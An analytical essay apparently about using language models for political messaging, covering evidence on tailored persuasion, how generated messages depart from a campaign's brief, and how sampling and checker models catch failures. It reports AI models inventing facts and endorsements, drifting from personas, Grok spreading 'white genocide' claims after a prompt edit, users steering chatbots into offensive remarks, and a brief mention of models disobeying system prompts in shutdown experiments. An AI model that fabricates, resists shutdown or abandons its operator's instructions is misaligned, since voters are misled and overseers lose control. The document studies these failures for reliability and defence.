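Microtargeting means using data about recipients to choose which political message each one gets. It works only if people differ in which message moves them most. Suppose an argument about cost moves older readers by 5 points and younger readers by 3, while an argument about fairness does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending everyone the same argument moves them by an average of 4 points, and sending each group its stronger argument moves them by 5. If the cost argument works better on both groups, tailoring gains nothing, however good the data. Much research on political messages finds that a given message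 moves different kinds of people by similar amounts.

Tappin and colleagues tested tailoring in 2022 with advertisements made by people. MIT News reports in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that they first measured how more than 23,000 people responded to video advertisements for an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They used the results to train a program to choose the best advertisement for each kind of person, then tested it on another 5,000 people. Choosing by one characteristic, such as party, worked up to 70% better than showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The gain varied considerably between the two policies.

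A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from existing ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested tailoring with GPT-4 and 8,587 participants. Some people read a message of about 200 words tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, such as age, education and party. Others read a message tailored to characteristics they did not have, or the model's best message for a general reader. The table gives the effects in points, compared with a group that read no message.

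| Issue | Tailored correctly | Generic | Tailored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The generic message did slightly better on average than the correctly tailored one, though chance could explain the gap. The reported P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of tailoring relative to the generic message. A large benefit from tailoring is therefore unlikely, at least for this model and this way of prompting it. Messages tailored to nine characteristics did no better than messages tailored to one.

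Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for this result. The most persuasive argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have modeled the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or preference training may have led the model to portray each group as its most typical member, so that a message for "a Republican over 60" may read like a stereotype to an actual Republican over 60. This third explanation would connect the result to the repetition described above.

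Later experiments with GPT-4 had similar results. In two studies with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, Argyle and colleagues found that generic and tailored messages both moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. The samples were large enough to detect a gap of about 2 points. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write as a Democrat or a Republican for 4,955 readers. Matching the persona to the reader's party gave no overall advantage over using no persona. Readers identified the persona's party only 46% of the time, so this was a weak test of whether people are persuaded more by their own side.

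### Why other studies find a benefit

Studies of tailoring to personality have had more favourable results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found benefits in marketing, politics and health from messages that ChatGPT fitted to personality, values or political leaning. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) studied openness to experience, the tendency to seek novelty rather than prefer the familiar. Participants each rated ten advertisements, and rated them less persuasive the further the style was from their own level of openness. The slope of this decline was −0.07 and −0.08 in two studies of real Facebook advertisements, −0.03 for versions rewritten by ChatGPT, and −0.01 for versions by the older GPT-3, which was not statistically significant. *Warning people that they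 are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that matched advertisements kept an advantage even when pop-ups warned people about the targeting.

Simchon and colleagues calculated that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of an advertisement would pass the middle of a five-point scale, so the figure doesn't estimate votes gained, and they did not measure whether anyone's opinion of the policy changed. They defend using ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes and intentions, but that leaves most of the variation unexplained. In other work, changes in people's evaluations have not reliably led to changes in behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language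 and personality changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

Simchon and colleagues compared better matches with worse ones, so their result combines any benefit of a good match with the harm of a bad one. In the table above, correct tailoring did 1.7 points better than wrong tailoring but 1.4 points worse than the generic message, so the same experiment could be reported as evidence for or against tailoring, though neither difference was statistically significant. An operator deciding whether to tailor at all needs the comparison with a good generic message.

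Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, made both comparisons and measured behaviour. Participants read six short appeals for cancer charities and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. People wrote some of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. The tailored appeals were matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored appeals did worse. In the second, with 642 people, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, against 11.1% for generic and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones.

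Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 appeals, but the human writers changed from people trained in behavioural science to members of the public writing for readers like themselves. That may have improved the human tailoring, although the researchers found no reliable difference in the benefit of tailoring between human and generated appeals. A gain of 2.6 percentage points is worth only about a quarter of a cent, and people may behave differently with larger sums.

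Even a chatbot without any personal data can adapt its arguments to what the person has just said in a conversation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on short debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 with personal data and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This result doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, though people often cite it as proof that personalisation works, because it compares a model that had data with humans. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the data. After fixing a calculation error, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to rule out either no benefit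 or a large one. The much larger *Levers* study, which a later section covers, found that personalisation mattered less than post-training and prompting.

Tailoring may still be useful despite these results. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts themselves said they expected other experiments to find an advantage. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises older research on printed health advice, which found a benefit from tailoring across 57 studies. Those leaflets drew on people's behaviour as well as their demographics, and a smoker's failed attempts to quit are probably more useful to a writer than the smoker's age and party. But for a single political message tailored to demographics, the best current estimate of the gain over a good generic message is close to zero.

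### What tailoring costs

Tailored messages can be wrong about the reader, a risk that a generic message avoids. In the experiments, people described themselves, whereas operators often rely on purchased or inferred data. Hackenburg and Margetts found that wrongly tailored messages were 3.1 points less persuasive than the generic message. If a better model could gain 1 point by tailoring correctly, and still lost 3.1 points when it was wrong, the operator's data would have to be right for about three readers in four before tailoring did better on average. Real records usually get some characteristics right and others wrong, so the true threshold may be lower.

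Tailoring also raises the cost of review. A campaign can check one generic message for less than a dollar and send it to 100,000 people. If it writes a separate message for each person, checking them all would cost about $56,000, given the wages and usable-output rate assumed earlier. Checking one message for each of 24 groups, the number Caffier and colleagues used, would cost about $13. Since neither Tappin's team nor Hackenburg and Margetts found any gain from adding more characteristics, a few versions for broad groups would probably provide most of any benefit. Somebody should still read those versions side by side, because LaChapelle and Tucker warn that a model writing for groups with competing interests may take a different position for each and commit the campaign to promises it never made.

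## Why generated messages depart from the operator's brief

A model can write a promise that the campaign never made even when the brief forbids it, because an instruction makes words more or less likely without guaranteeing or excluding any. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model continues "If elected, I will" with "cut taxes" in 12% of drafts, and that an instruction not to promise tax cuts might reduce this to 0.3%. In those drafts, the model continues from the promise it has just written and probably specifies which taxes and by how much.

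Reducing the randomness of a model's output doesn't ensure that the message follows the brief. An operator who always takes the most probable token gets the same draft every time, even if that draft is off-message. The operator can use ordinary software to add wording that has to be exact, such as a legal disclaimer, after the model has finished.

### Instructions missed or over-applied

A brief usually contains many requirements, so a model that rarely misses any particular one can still miss at least one in a large share of its messages. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,471 tasks with requirements about content and manner, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience. On average, the models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but they met every requirement in only 53% to 77% of tasks, depending on the model.

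The tasks averaged 6.8 requirements each. If misses were independent, a model that met each requirement 90.6% of the time would complete 51% of such tasks (0.906^6.8), which is close to the bottom of the observed range. The models met individual requirements about as often in long lists as in short ones, but each style rule an operator adds to a brief is another requirement they can miss. Success on whole tasks fell from 76% with one to three requirements to 28% with 15 to 20.

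These figures are not estimates of p, the usable-output rate, because an operator might still send a post that missed one rule about tone. In one respect, the test was also easier than real use, because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete within eight attempts, which removed briefs that contradict themselves. That model scored highest, but its lead is doubtful because it also wrote the tasks and served as one of the three judges. Newer models have since replaced it and probably do better.

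Models are much worse at following exact requirements of form. On a separate set of tasks whose requirements a program could check, such as placing a keyword at a given position, the 14 models met only 37.5% of the individual requirements. Few operators have requirements like these, but many need to control length. Olejnik asked small models for replies of about 300 characters, and when they answered a post, only 3% to 25% of their replies came within 20% of that length. Letting one open model reason before it answered raised its score on Xu and colleagues' format tasks from 22% to 38%, but made its output about eight times as long. Operators can also use a character counter to reject overlong drafts at almost no cost.

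A model can also apply an instruction in conversations where it is irrelevant. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then brought up attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying the change had bypassed its normal review of prompts.

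xAI did not disclose the altered wording, but the way system prompts work suggests an explanation. The system prompt accompanies every request, so the new instruction was part of the text the model processed before it answered a question about baseball. Unless an instruction of this kind is tied firmly to relevant questions, it makes its topic likelier everywhere. The library campaign from the previous section could have the same trouble on a smaller scale. If its brief includes a paragraph on how to answer complaints about the library's director, some posts about children's story time may start defending the director.

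Grok's case also shows that a single edit can affect many posts. A human writer might query a strange new instruction, and would write only a few posts before someone noticed. SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish its system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring. According to The Decoder (2025), the company had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. In July the chatbot went wrong again and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes an expert who thought further changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

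### Refusals, hedges and concessions

Before an operator writes the brief, the developer has trained the model to decline some requests and to treat contested subjects with balance. This training makes phrases such as "critics argue" or "I can't help with" more likely, which the brief has to counteract. The best-known result came in 2023, when Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's refusal messages.

Outright refusal is now a small problem for many operators. Olejnik's four small models never refused in 11,520 political replies, even in far-left and far-right personas. Hedged or partial answers are more common. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for and against paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, and had another model score how fully each answer did what the prompt asked. Seven leading models scored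 between 64% and 88%, with both refusals and hedged or partial answers lowering the score. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity, but when asked for the same about Islam it declined to write a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

Developers who try to remove political slant can make hedging worse. Phan and colleagues found that training a model only for balanced framing made it more cautious, because an answer that commits to nothing looks balanced. When they also rewarded direct, substantive answers, training on about 1,000 prompts raised a small open model's helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. Much of the hedging therefore comes from how developers train models, and an operator with an open model can change it to some extent, but one who rents a model has to accept the developer's choices.

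Models hedge even when instructed to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four companies' models as persuaders and found large differences in how much they hedged. OpenAI's model had an average hedging rating of 3.1, Anthropic's and xAI's about 2.3, and Google's 1.9. All four hedged more, by 0.4 to 0.6 points, under a second prompt labelled "info".

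*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models on 14 topics and found that they hedged arguments against a proposition more than arguments for it, by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The gap appeared in all 16 languages and was larger than average in English and German. A campaign to stop a bypass may therefore get more heavily hedged copy than a campaign to build it, even from an otherwise identical brief. Whether this counts as off-message depends on the format, since a fair concession may suit a two-page letter but can take up half of a 30-word post.

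A model can abandon its assigned position when the facts contradict it. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 act as a charitable advocate who looks for the valid core of a political statement. The model received a fact-check of each of 30 statements and assessed each statement five times. It kept to the role in all 44 assessments where it rated the statement's factual basis as good, in 18 of the 35 where the statement was opinion or impossible to verify, and in none of the 71 where it judged that the statement distorted the facts.

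Dietrich concludes that the model's grasp of the facts overrode its role, but the prompt also contained a rule giving the fact-check priority, so the model may have been following that rule. The comparison with Mistral Large, which kept to the role in 67% of its assessments, has another weakness, because Mistral Large also classified the assessments. Still, the result suggests that an operator whose case rests on a false claim may get a message that undermines that case. This is useful to an honest operator, who can use the draft to find the error in the brief.

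### Invented facts and experiences

A model writes a statistic the same way it writes any other phrase. If a draft reaches "Last year the library lent" and the brief contains no figure, a number is still the most natural continuation, and the model can supply a believable one. If an operator requests three statistics but the source material contains only two, a model that follows instructions literally is more likely to make up the third. Training a model to be more persuasive can reduce its accuracy further, as a later section explains.

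Recent tests of how often chatbots get political facts wrong have produced very different results. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about news topics to four leading chatbots, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. In Scotland, the think tank Demos found misinformation in the answers to 34% of its questions about three constituencies. According to Anchor Change, the chatbots invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and told people they needed identification to vote when they did not. But CyberScoop describes 2026 tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which the error rates of two models had dropped to zero.

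The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Large American states get far more coverage than a Scottish constituency, so a model has more to draw on. Answers without errors could still be incomplete. ChatGPT left candidates out of its lists for governors' primaries 88.9% of the time. A reviewer who only checks whether each statement is true will miss these omissions.

None of these tests gave the model a brief. An operator who supplies the relevant facts should get fewer errors, although the model can still add its own details. Models seem prone to errors about endorsements. Matt Lusty, a Utah campaign consultant, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should support as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate, citing an endorsement that Donald Trump had not given.

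Persona briefs encourage models to invent details. If an operator tells a model to write as a nurse who supports the library, the model is likely to add a night shift, a tired child and a favourite reading room, none of which existed. In a Reddit experiment covered later, accounts posted under wholly invented identities. A charity that signs a letter containing such inventions has told its donors something false.

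### Personas and positions that change during a conversation

As a conversation grows, the brief becomes a smaller share of the text the model processes. In the chatbot example from the cost section, the brief had 1,000 tokens, each voter message had 30 and each reply had 250. The brief makes up 97% of the text the bot processes for its first reply and a third for its eighth. Models don't weigh every token equally, so the brief's influence may not shrink in proportion. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models followed their original instructions less closely as conversations grew. One study found significant drift within eight rounds, and its authors suspected that the model was giving less weight to the system prompt.

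Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested how well 11 models, mostly small or open ones, kept following rules over conversations of 50 turns. The rules covered style and format, and real users had given them to chatbots. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Rules the model had to follow | Average of all models | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
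|---|---|---|
| One rule, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three rules, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Replacing a rule temporarily restored accuracy to its starting level. This suggests that models follow recent instructions better than old ones, and that operators lose control faster when they add corrections during a conversation than when they put everything in the brief.

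Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no decline between four and ten turns, and models followed rules from the first turn as reliably as recent ones. One reason for the difference is the length of the conversations. Another is that Xu and colleagues had a strong model write all the earlier replies in advance and tested only the final one, so a model's own small lapses could not accumulate. Canaverde and colleagues let each model continue from its own replies, as a real chatbot does.

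Most campaign conversations are probably too short for the worst departures from the brief. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, told NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5% to 10% of people answer a text, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more. On those figures, at most 2% of recipients exchange ten or more texts. They are also the most engaged people the campaign reaches, and some talk to the bot for hours.

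The topic of a conversation, as well as its length, can lead a chatbot away from the operator's brief. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how closely the internal activity of three open models matched a pattern typical of their default assistant persona. All three moved away from that pattern in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. A voter who tells a campaign's chatbot about a bereavement, or asks whether it is conscious, may therefore get replies in a voice the campaign never tested.

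The position a model takes can also change. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models agreed more with a claim when the prompt included arguments for it, and less when it included arguments against it. In the staged debates of *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models playing Republicans changed their attitudes more than models playing Democrats, which the paper attributes to an underlying lean towards the Democrats. A model can also concede a reader's argument without changing sides, and *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) records concessions and changes of side separately. A concession alone may still harm a campaign if a reader shares a screenshot of it.

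Olejnik's tests of political personas suggest the opposite. He gave four small models eight personas, each with an ideology, a style, a tone and an instruction, such as to disagree or be sceptical. The models replied to 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In half the tests a model answered the original post, and in the other half it answered the comment that had persuaded the original poster, so it had to deal with an opposing argument.

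Qwen3, one of the four models, also scored all the replies. They got a little over 4 out of 5 for matching their personas, and answering an opponent hardly changed that score. But when the far-left and far-right personas answered an opponent, the share of their replies that were extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%, an increase that an operator checking only for the right voice would have missed. Olejnik counted a reply as extreme if it expressed the ideology forcefully and contained explicit signs of it, such as nationalist or revolutionary themes.

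The tone set in the brief strongly affected how often replies were extreme. When answering opponents, an aggressive and sarcastic far-right persona produced extreme content in 94% to 97% of replies, and an empathetic and analytical one in 37% to 67%. One of Olejnik's personas with clashing traits, a right-wing persona meant to be both empathetic and sarcastic, scored about half a point lower when the judging model could see the thread, which suggests that some drift starts with a brief that asks for incompatible traits.

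No people rated the replies, and the judging model scored some of its own. Extreme content from a persona told to be extreme also isn't necessarily off-message, but it is if the operator wanted a firm voice and got replies that a platform would remove. The results may differ from those of the debate studies because Olejnik's models wrote only one reply to each opponent, which left no time for their personas to weaken. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites research in which instructions to debate made personas less stable when models talked to one another. An argument can apparently strengthen a persona at first and weaken it later, though no study here followed the same personas through both stages.

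### Readers who lead a chatbot off-message

In a conversation, the reader writes part of the prompt. Developers train models to give an operator's system prompt priority over a user's messages, but this is another learned tendency and can fail. Dietrich cites shutdown experiments in which models disobeyed system prompts more readily than instructions from users. A hostile reader can also ask the same question repeatedly. If it draws an embarrassing reply only once in a hundred attempts, someone who asks it a hundred times will probably get one.

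The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down after users got it to praise Hitler in less than a day. A similar political case arose in the 2026 race for a congressional seat in San Francisco. On 3 August, state senator Scott Wiener's campaign launched ConnieChan.ai, which used Anthropic's Claude to answer questions in the voice of his opponent, Connie Chan. The site described the bot as trained to say no to any idea, and a spokesman told Gazetteer SF that it presented "100% Connie Chan's record" (*A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic*).

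Scott Wiener's campaign chatbot received 5,058 questions in 27 hours, by the campaign's count. Critics said its answers included remarks about the accent and citizenship of Chan, who emigrated from Hong Kong as a teenager. Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026) reports that Wiener accused Chan's staff of bombarding the bot with malicious questions, which she denied. His campaign maintained that the bot had rejected those attempts, but GrowSF's *Fake Outrage Season Is Here* (2026), which takes Wiener's side, says that repeated prompting eventually produced a line about a "San Francisco accent". By the end of the week Wiener had removed the bot and apologised.

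Hostile questions explain only part of this. The campaign had asked for mockery of a real person in that person's own voice, and a joke about an accent is close to what it requested. David Evan Harris, a lecturer at Berkeley, told Axios that campaigns should expect offensive output because researchers have repeatedly documented bias in these systems.

Political consultants disagreed about whether the bot had failed. Nate Ballard told Mission Local (2026) that Wiener could have spent $1 million on television without getting as much attention. Jim Ross thought the bot had backfired by confirming that Wiener was close to the technology industry and did not understand the Chinese community. Both may be right, since the bot got people talking about Chan's record and Wiener's judgement.

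### Whether approved material keeps a chatbot on message

Campaign professionals are just as divided over chatbots that speak for a candidate as over AI that mocks an opponent. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that the technology "helps campaigns do more with less". Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which runs texting for progressive campaigns, thought the risk of false information outweighed the benefits and warned that people could lead a bot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Josh Justice of the texting company Peerly called it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters. The keenest advocates sell chatbots and these two critics sell older kinds of texting, so both sides have money at stake. Some campaigns use the bots despite misgivings. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against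 AI" but had adopted a chatbot to hear from more voters (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

Vendors reply that a bot restricted to approved material will stay on message. In *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, published in Campaigns & Elections, Tom Carroll, chief executive of the texting company Convos, writes that bots should work from campaign-approved documents and verified public information, keep records that staff can review, and pass sensitive or unexpected questions to a person. The launch announcement for a rival, aKillion, published by its partner Subtext in June 2026, describes a candidate persona that needs no "manual oversight", but also says the system sends complex conversations to staff. It gives figures for responses, clicks and donations but none for wrong answers.

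Giving a model approved documents makes their contents more likely to appear in its answers, but does not restrict it to them. The model can still draw on everything it learned in its original training and fill gaps with something plausible. The few tests by journalists are consistent with this. In 2024 Bentley Hensel, who was running against the Virginia congressman Don Beyer, built a bot to stand in for Beyer at a debate, using Beyer's official websites, press releases and federal campaign data. According to Gizmodo, the bot answered most policy questions properly when Reuters tried it, but it said Beyer had endorsed nobody for president, although he had endorsed Kamala Harris.

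Ashley, a bot that phoned voters for a Pennsylvania candidate, had similar trouble. Swenson reports in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that it described the candidate's positions clearly and accurately but gave false information when the conversation moved to other subjects. Approved material seems to help most with questions the campaign expected. These were brief tests of two bots built on older models, so they can't be used to estimate how often today's products fail.

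Carroll's rule about passing unexpected questions to a person addresses the right weakness, but the bot first has to detect that a question is unexpected. Hensel's bot evidently did not detect that its material did not settle the question about Beyer's endorsement. Staff can't catch such mistakes beforehand when the product promises voters an answer within 30 seconds. According to Wilson, a person usually writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over when the voter replies, so the campaign has approved only that first text.

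## How departures add up over thousands of messages, and what checking catches

A campaign that approves only the first text needs to know how often the chatbot's later replies will go off-message. Call that share q. It is usually much smaller than the share of drafts an operator would reject, since many rejected drafts are merely dull. If every reply has the same independent chance of failing, N replies contain about Nq failures, and the chance of at least one is:

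1 − (1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that any one reply fails, is 0.1%, then the chance of at least one failure is 10% in 100 replies and 63% in 1,000. In 100,000 replies, the operator should expect about 100 failures. To have a 95% chance of sending 100,000 replies without a failure, the operator would need a q of about one in two million.

Some vendors already work at this scale. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR in July 2026 that his company had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations with voters that year. If the bot sent four replies in each conversation, it sent about 100,000 in total. If 0.1% of replies were off-message (q = 0.1%), about one conversation in 250 would contain an off-message reply.

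### Failures with a common cause

Some questions are much more likely than others to draw a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each question, the probability that a model's answer will show a given unwanted behaviour. When these probabilities differ, the chance of at least one failure across N questions is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N), where each q is the probability for one question, and much of the risk often comes from the few largest values. An average of 0.1% could mean that every question goes wrong once in a thousand tries, or that one question in a thousand goes wrong every time. In the second case, a campaign that knows which question goes wrong can fix the problem by writing that answer itself.

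Jones and colleagues also found that the largest probabilities grow predictably with the number of questions, so a small test can forecast a larger deployment. They used 900 requests for dangerous information to predict the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn an operator of trouble, but too rough for the operator to know whether to expect ten failures or a hundred.

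Failures also cluster because every message comes from the same brief and the same model. Suppose a brief has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that puts a false claim into 10% of messages. Over many campaigns of 100,000 messages, that averages 100 false messages per campaign, the same as independent errors at a rate of 0.1%. But 99 campaigns in 100 would send no false messages, and the other would send 10,000. Grok's "white genocide" replies were a failure of this kind. SpaceDaily reports that Grok began deleting the replies after a backlash, when users had already read them.

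An operator can easily find a common fault before sending the messages. If it affects 10% of messages, someone who reads 30 has a 96% chance of seeing it. The operator has to repeat this check after every change to the brief or the model, because the earlier sample was produced with the old version.

### What a sample can establish

If the failure rate q were 0.1%, the chance of finding no failures in n random messages would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 messages. An operator who reads 3,000 messages and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that q is below 0.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, written for small medical trials, gives the upper limit after n clean results as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. By that rule, 300 clean messages rule out only rates above 1%, so a campaign of 100,000 could still contain 1,000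 failures.

At the wage and reviewing speed assumed earlier for a charity, reading 3,000 messages costs about $830, and reading all 100,000 costs about $28,000. But the sample passes only if it contains no failures, and a system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would produce at least one in 3,000 messages 78% of the time. An operator willing to allow one failure would have to read about 4,700 messages to reach the same conclusion.

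Sampling is weakest against rare, severe failures. If one message in 20,000 contains something defamatory, a sample of 3,000 will miss the problem 86% of the time, and the full campaign of 100,000 will contain about five defamatory messages. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the operator would have to check 300,000 messages and find no failures, which is three times as many messages as the campaign will send. Researchers are looking for ways to generate rare failures deliberately. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares such methods and finds that no earlier training method beats a simple baseline. The baseline collects real examples of the behaviour by repeated sampling and trains the model to produce more, so it works only after the operator has found some examples.

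The sample also has to resemble what the operator will send. This is simple for a batch of finished posts, because the operator can draw from the batch itself. It is harder for a chatbot, because its replies don't exist until voters ask their questions, and a news story can change those questions overnight. Errors also tend to cluster within a conversation, so the operator learns more by checking one reply from each of 3,000 conversations than by checking every reply from a few hundred.

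All this assumes that the reader notices every failure. There is some evidence from medicine on how well people review machine drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were especially hard to spot. In an audit of 50 drafts, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One case can't establish a rate, but if reviewers caught only five in six failures, 3,000 apparently clean messages would show only that q was below 0.12%.

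### Checking every message with a second model

A second model can read every message before it goes out. Suppose q is 1%, so that 100,000 messages contain 1,000 failures. A checker that catches 90% of failures and wrongly stops 2% of good messages would hold back 900 failures and 1,980 good messages, 2,880 in all. About 100 failures would still go out. More than two-thirds of the stopped messages would be fine, because good messages far outnumber failures.

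The check itself is cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written answers. At the paper's prices, 100,000 verdicts on a single criterion would cost a little over $1 with Jev and about $37 to $410 with the three cheaper-tier language models it used. Those language models agreed with human labels 70% to 80% of the time on yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice.

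Overall agreement doesn't show how many failures a checker would miss or how many good messages it would stop. Three other studies allow rough estimates of both:

- *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used a model to detect hateful text. On 900 new samples it caught 92% of the hateful ones, and 79% of the texts it flagged were hateful. Together with its overall accuracy of 91%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless texts.
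- *PROBE* (2026) had a model judge whether AI agents had followed four written policies. In 207 cases it missed only four violations but raised 121 false alarms. It therefore caught about 90% of violations, as in the worked example, but wrongly flagged 73% of the compliant cases.
- Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three models on a benchmark for detecting unsupported claims. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, on which guessing scores 0.5. The models scored about 0.78 when they could see the source material and about 0.58 when they could not.

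The table applies these results to 100,000 messages when q is 1%. The figures for Kumar and colleagues' models are based on the assumption that the models were equally accurate on good and bad items.

| Checker | Failures caught | Good messages stopped | Messages held back | Off-message share of those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Worked example | 90% | 2% | 2,880 | 0.10% |
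| Hateful text | 92% | 9% | 9,700 | 0.09% |
| Unsupported claims, source shown | 78% | 22% | 22,600 | 0.28% |
| Unsupported claims, source hidden | 58% | 42% | 42,200 | 0.73% |
| Written policies | 90% | 73% | 73,500 | 0.36% |

These tests contained many more violations than a campaign's output would, and perhaps harder ones, so the figures are only a guide. They suggest that the worked example is optimistic for anything subtler than abuse. This matters less for posts, where an operator can discard everything the checker stops and generate replacements for a few dollars, than for conversations, where stopping a reply keeps a voter waiting.

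A checker needs the source material that the message must match. If the brief says the library lent 210,000 books last year and a draft says 310,000, a checker without the brief can't spot the error. Kumar and colleagues found that using models that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for missing source material. On one benchmark, a checker given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) similarly reports that models checking claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were unreliable even with web search, but did well when given a curated set of fact-checks.

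Automatic rewriting can make answers worse if the checker can't see the requirements they must meet. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model's first answers met 84% of their requirements. After the model revised them using criticism from a checker that could not see the requirements, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without any criticism, its answers met 87%, and when it was given an accurate list of the failures, they met 90%.

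### Using a checker to estimate the failure rate

Checkers can be better at measuring a large body of text than at judging single messages. The automated fact-checker that Hackenburg and colleagues used on their persuasive conversations correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to compare sets of conversations, because individual errors partly cancel out, but it is weaker grounds for stopping a particular message. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates the rate of rule-breaking content by having a model label a sample. The model's labels must closely match experts' labels before anyone uses its estimates, and the developers repeat the comparison later in case the content or the model has changed.

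An operator who knows how often a checker errs can correct for it. If the checker flags a share s of messages, catches a share c of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good messages, then:

q = (s − f)/(c − f)

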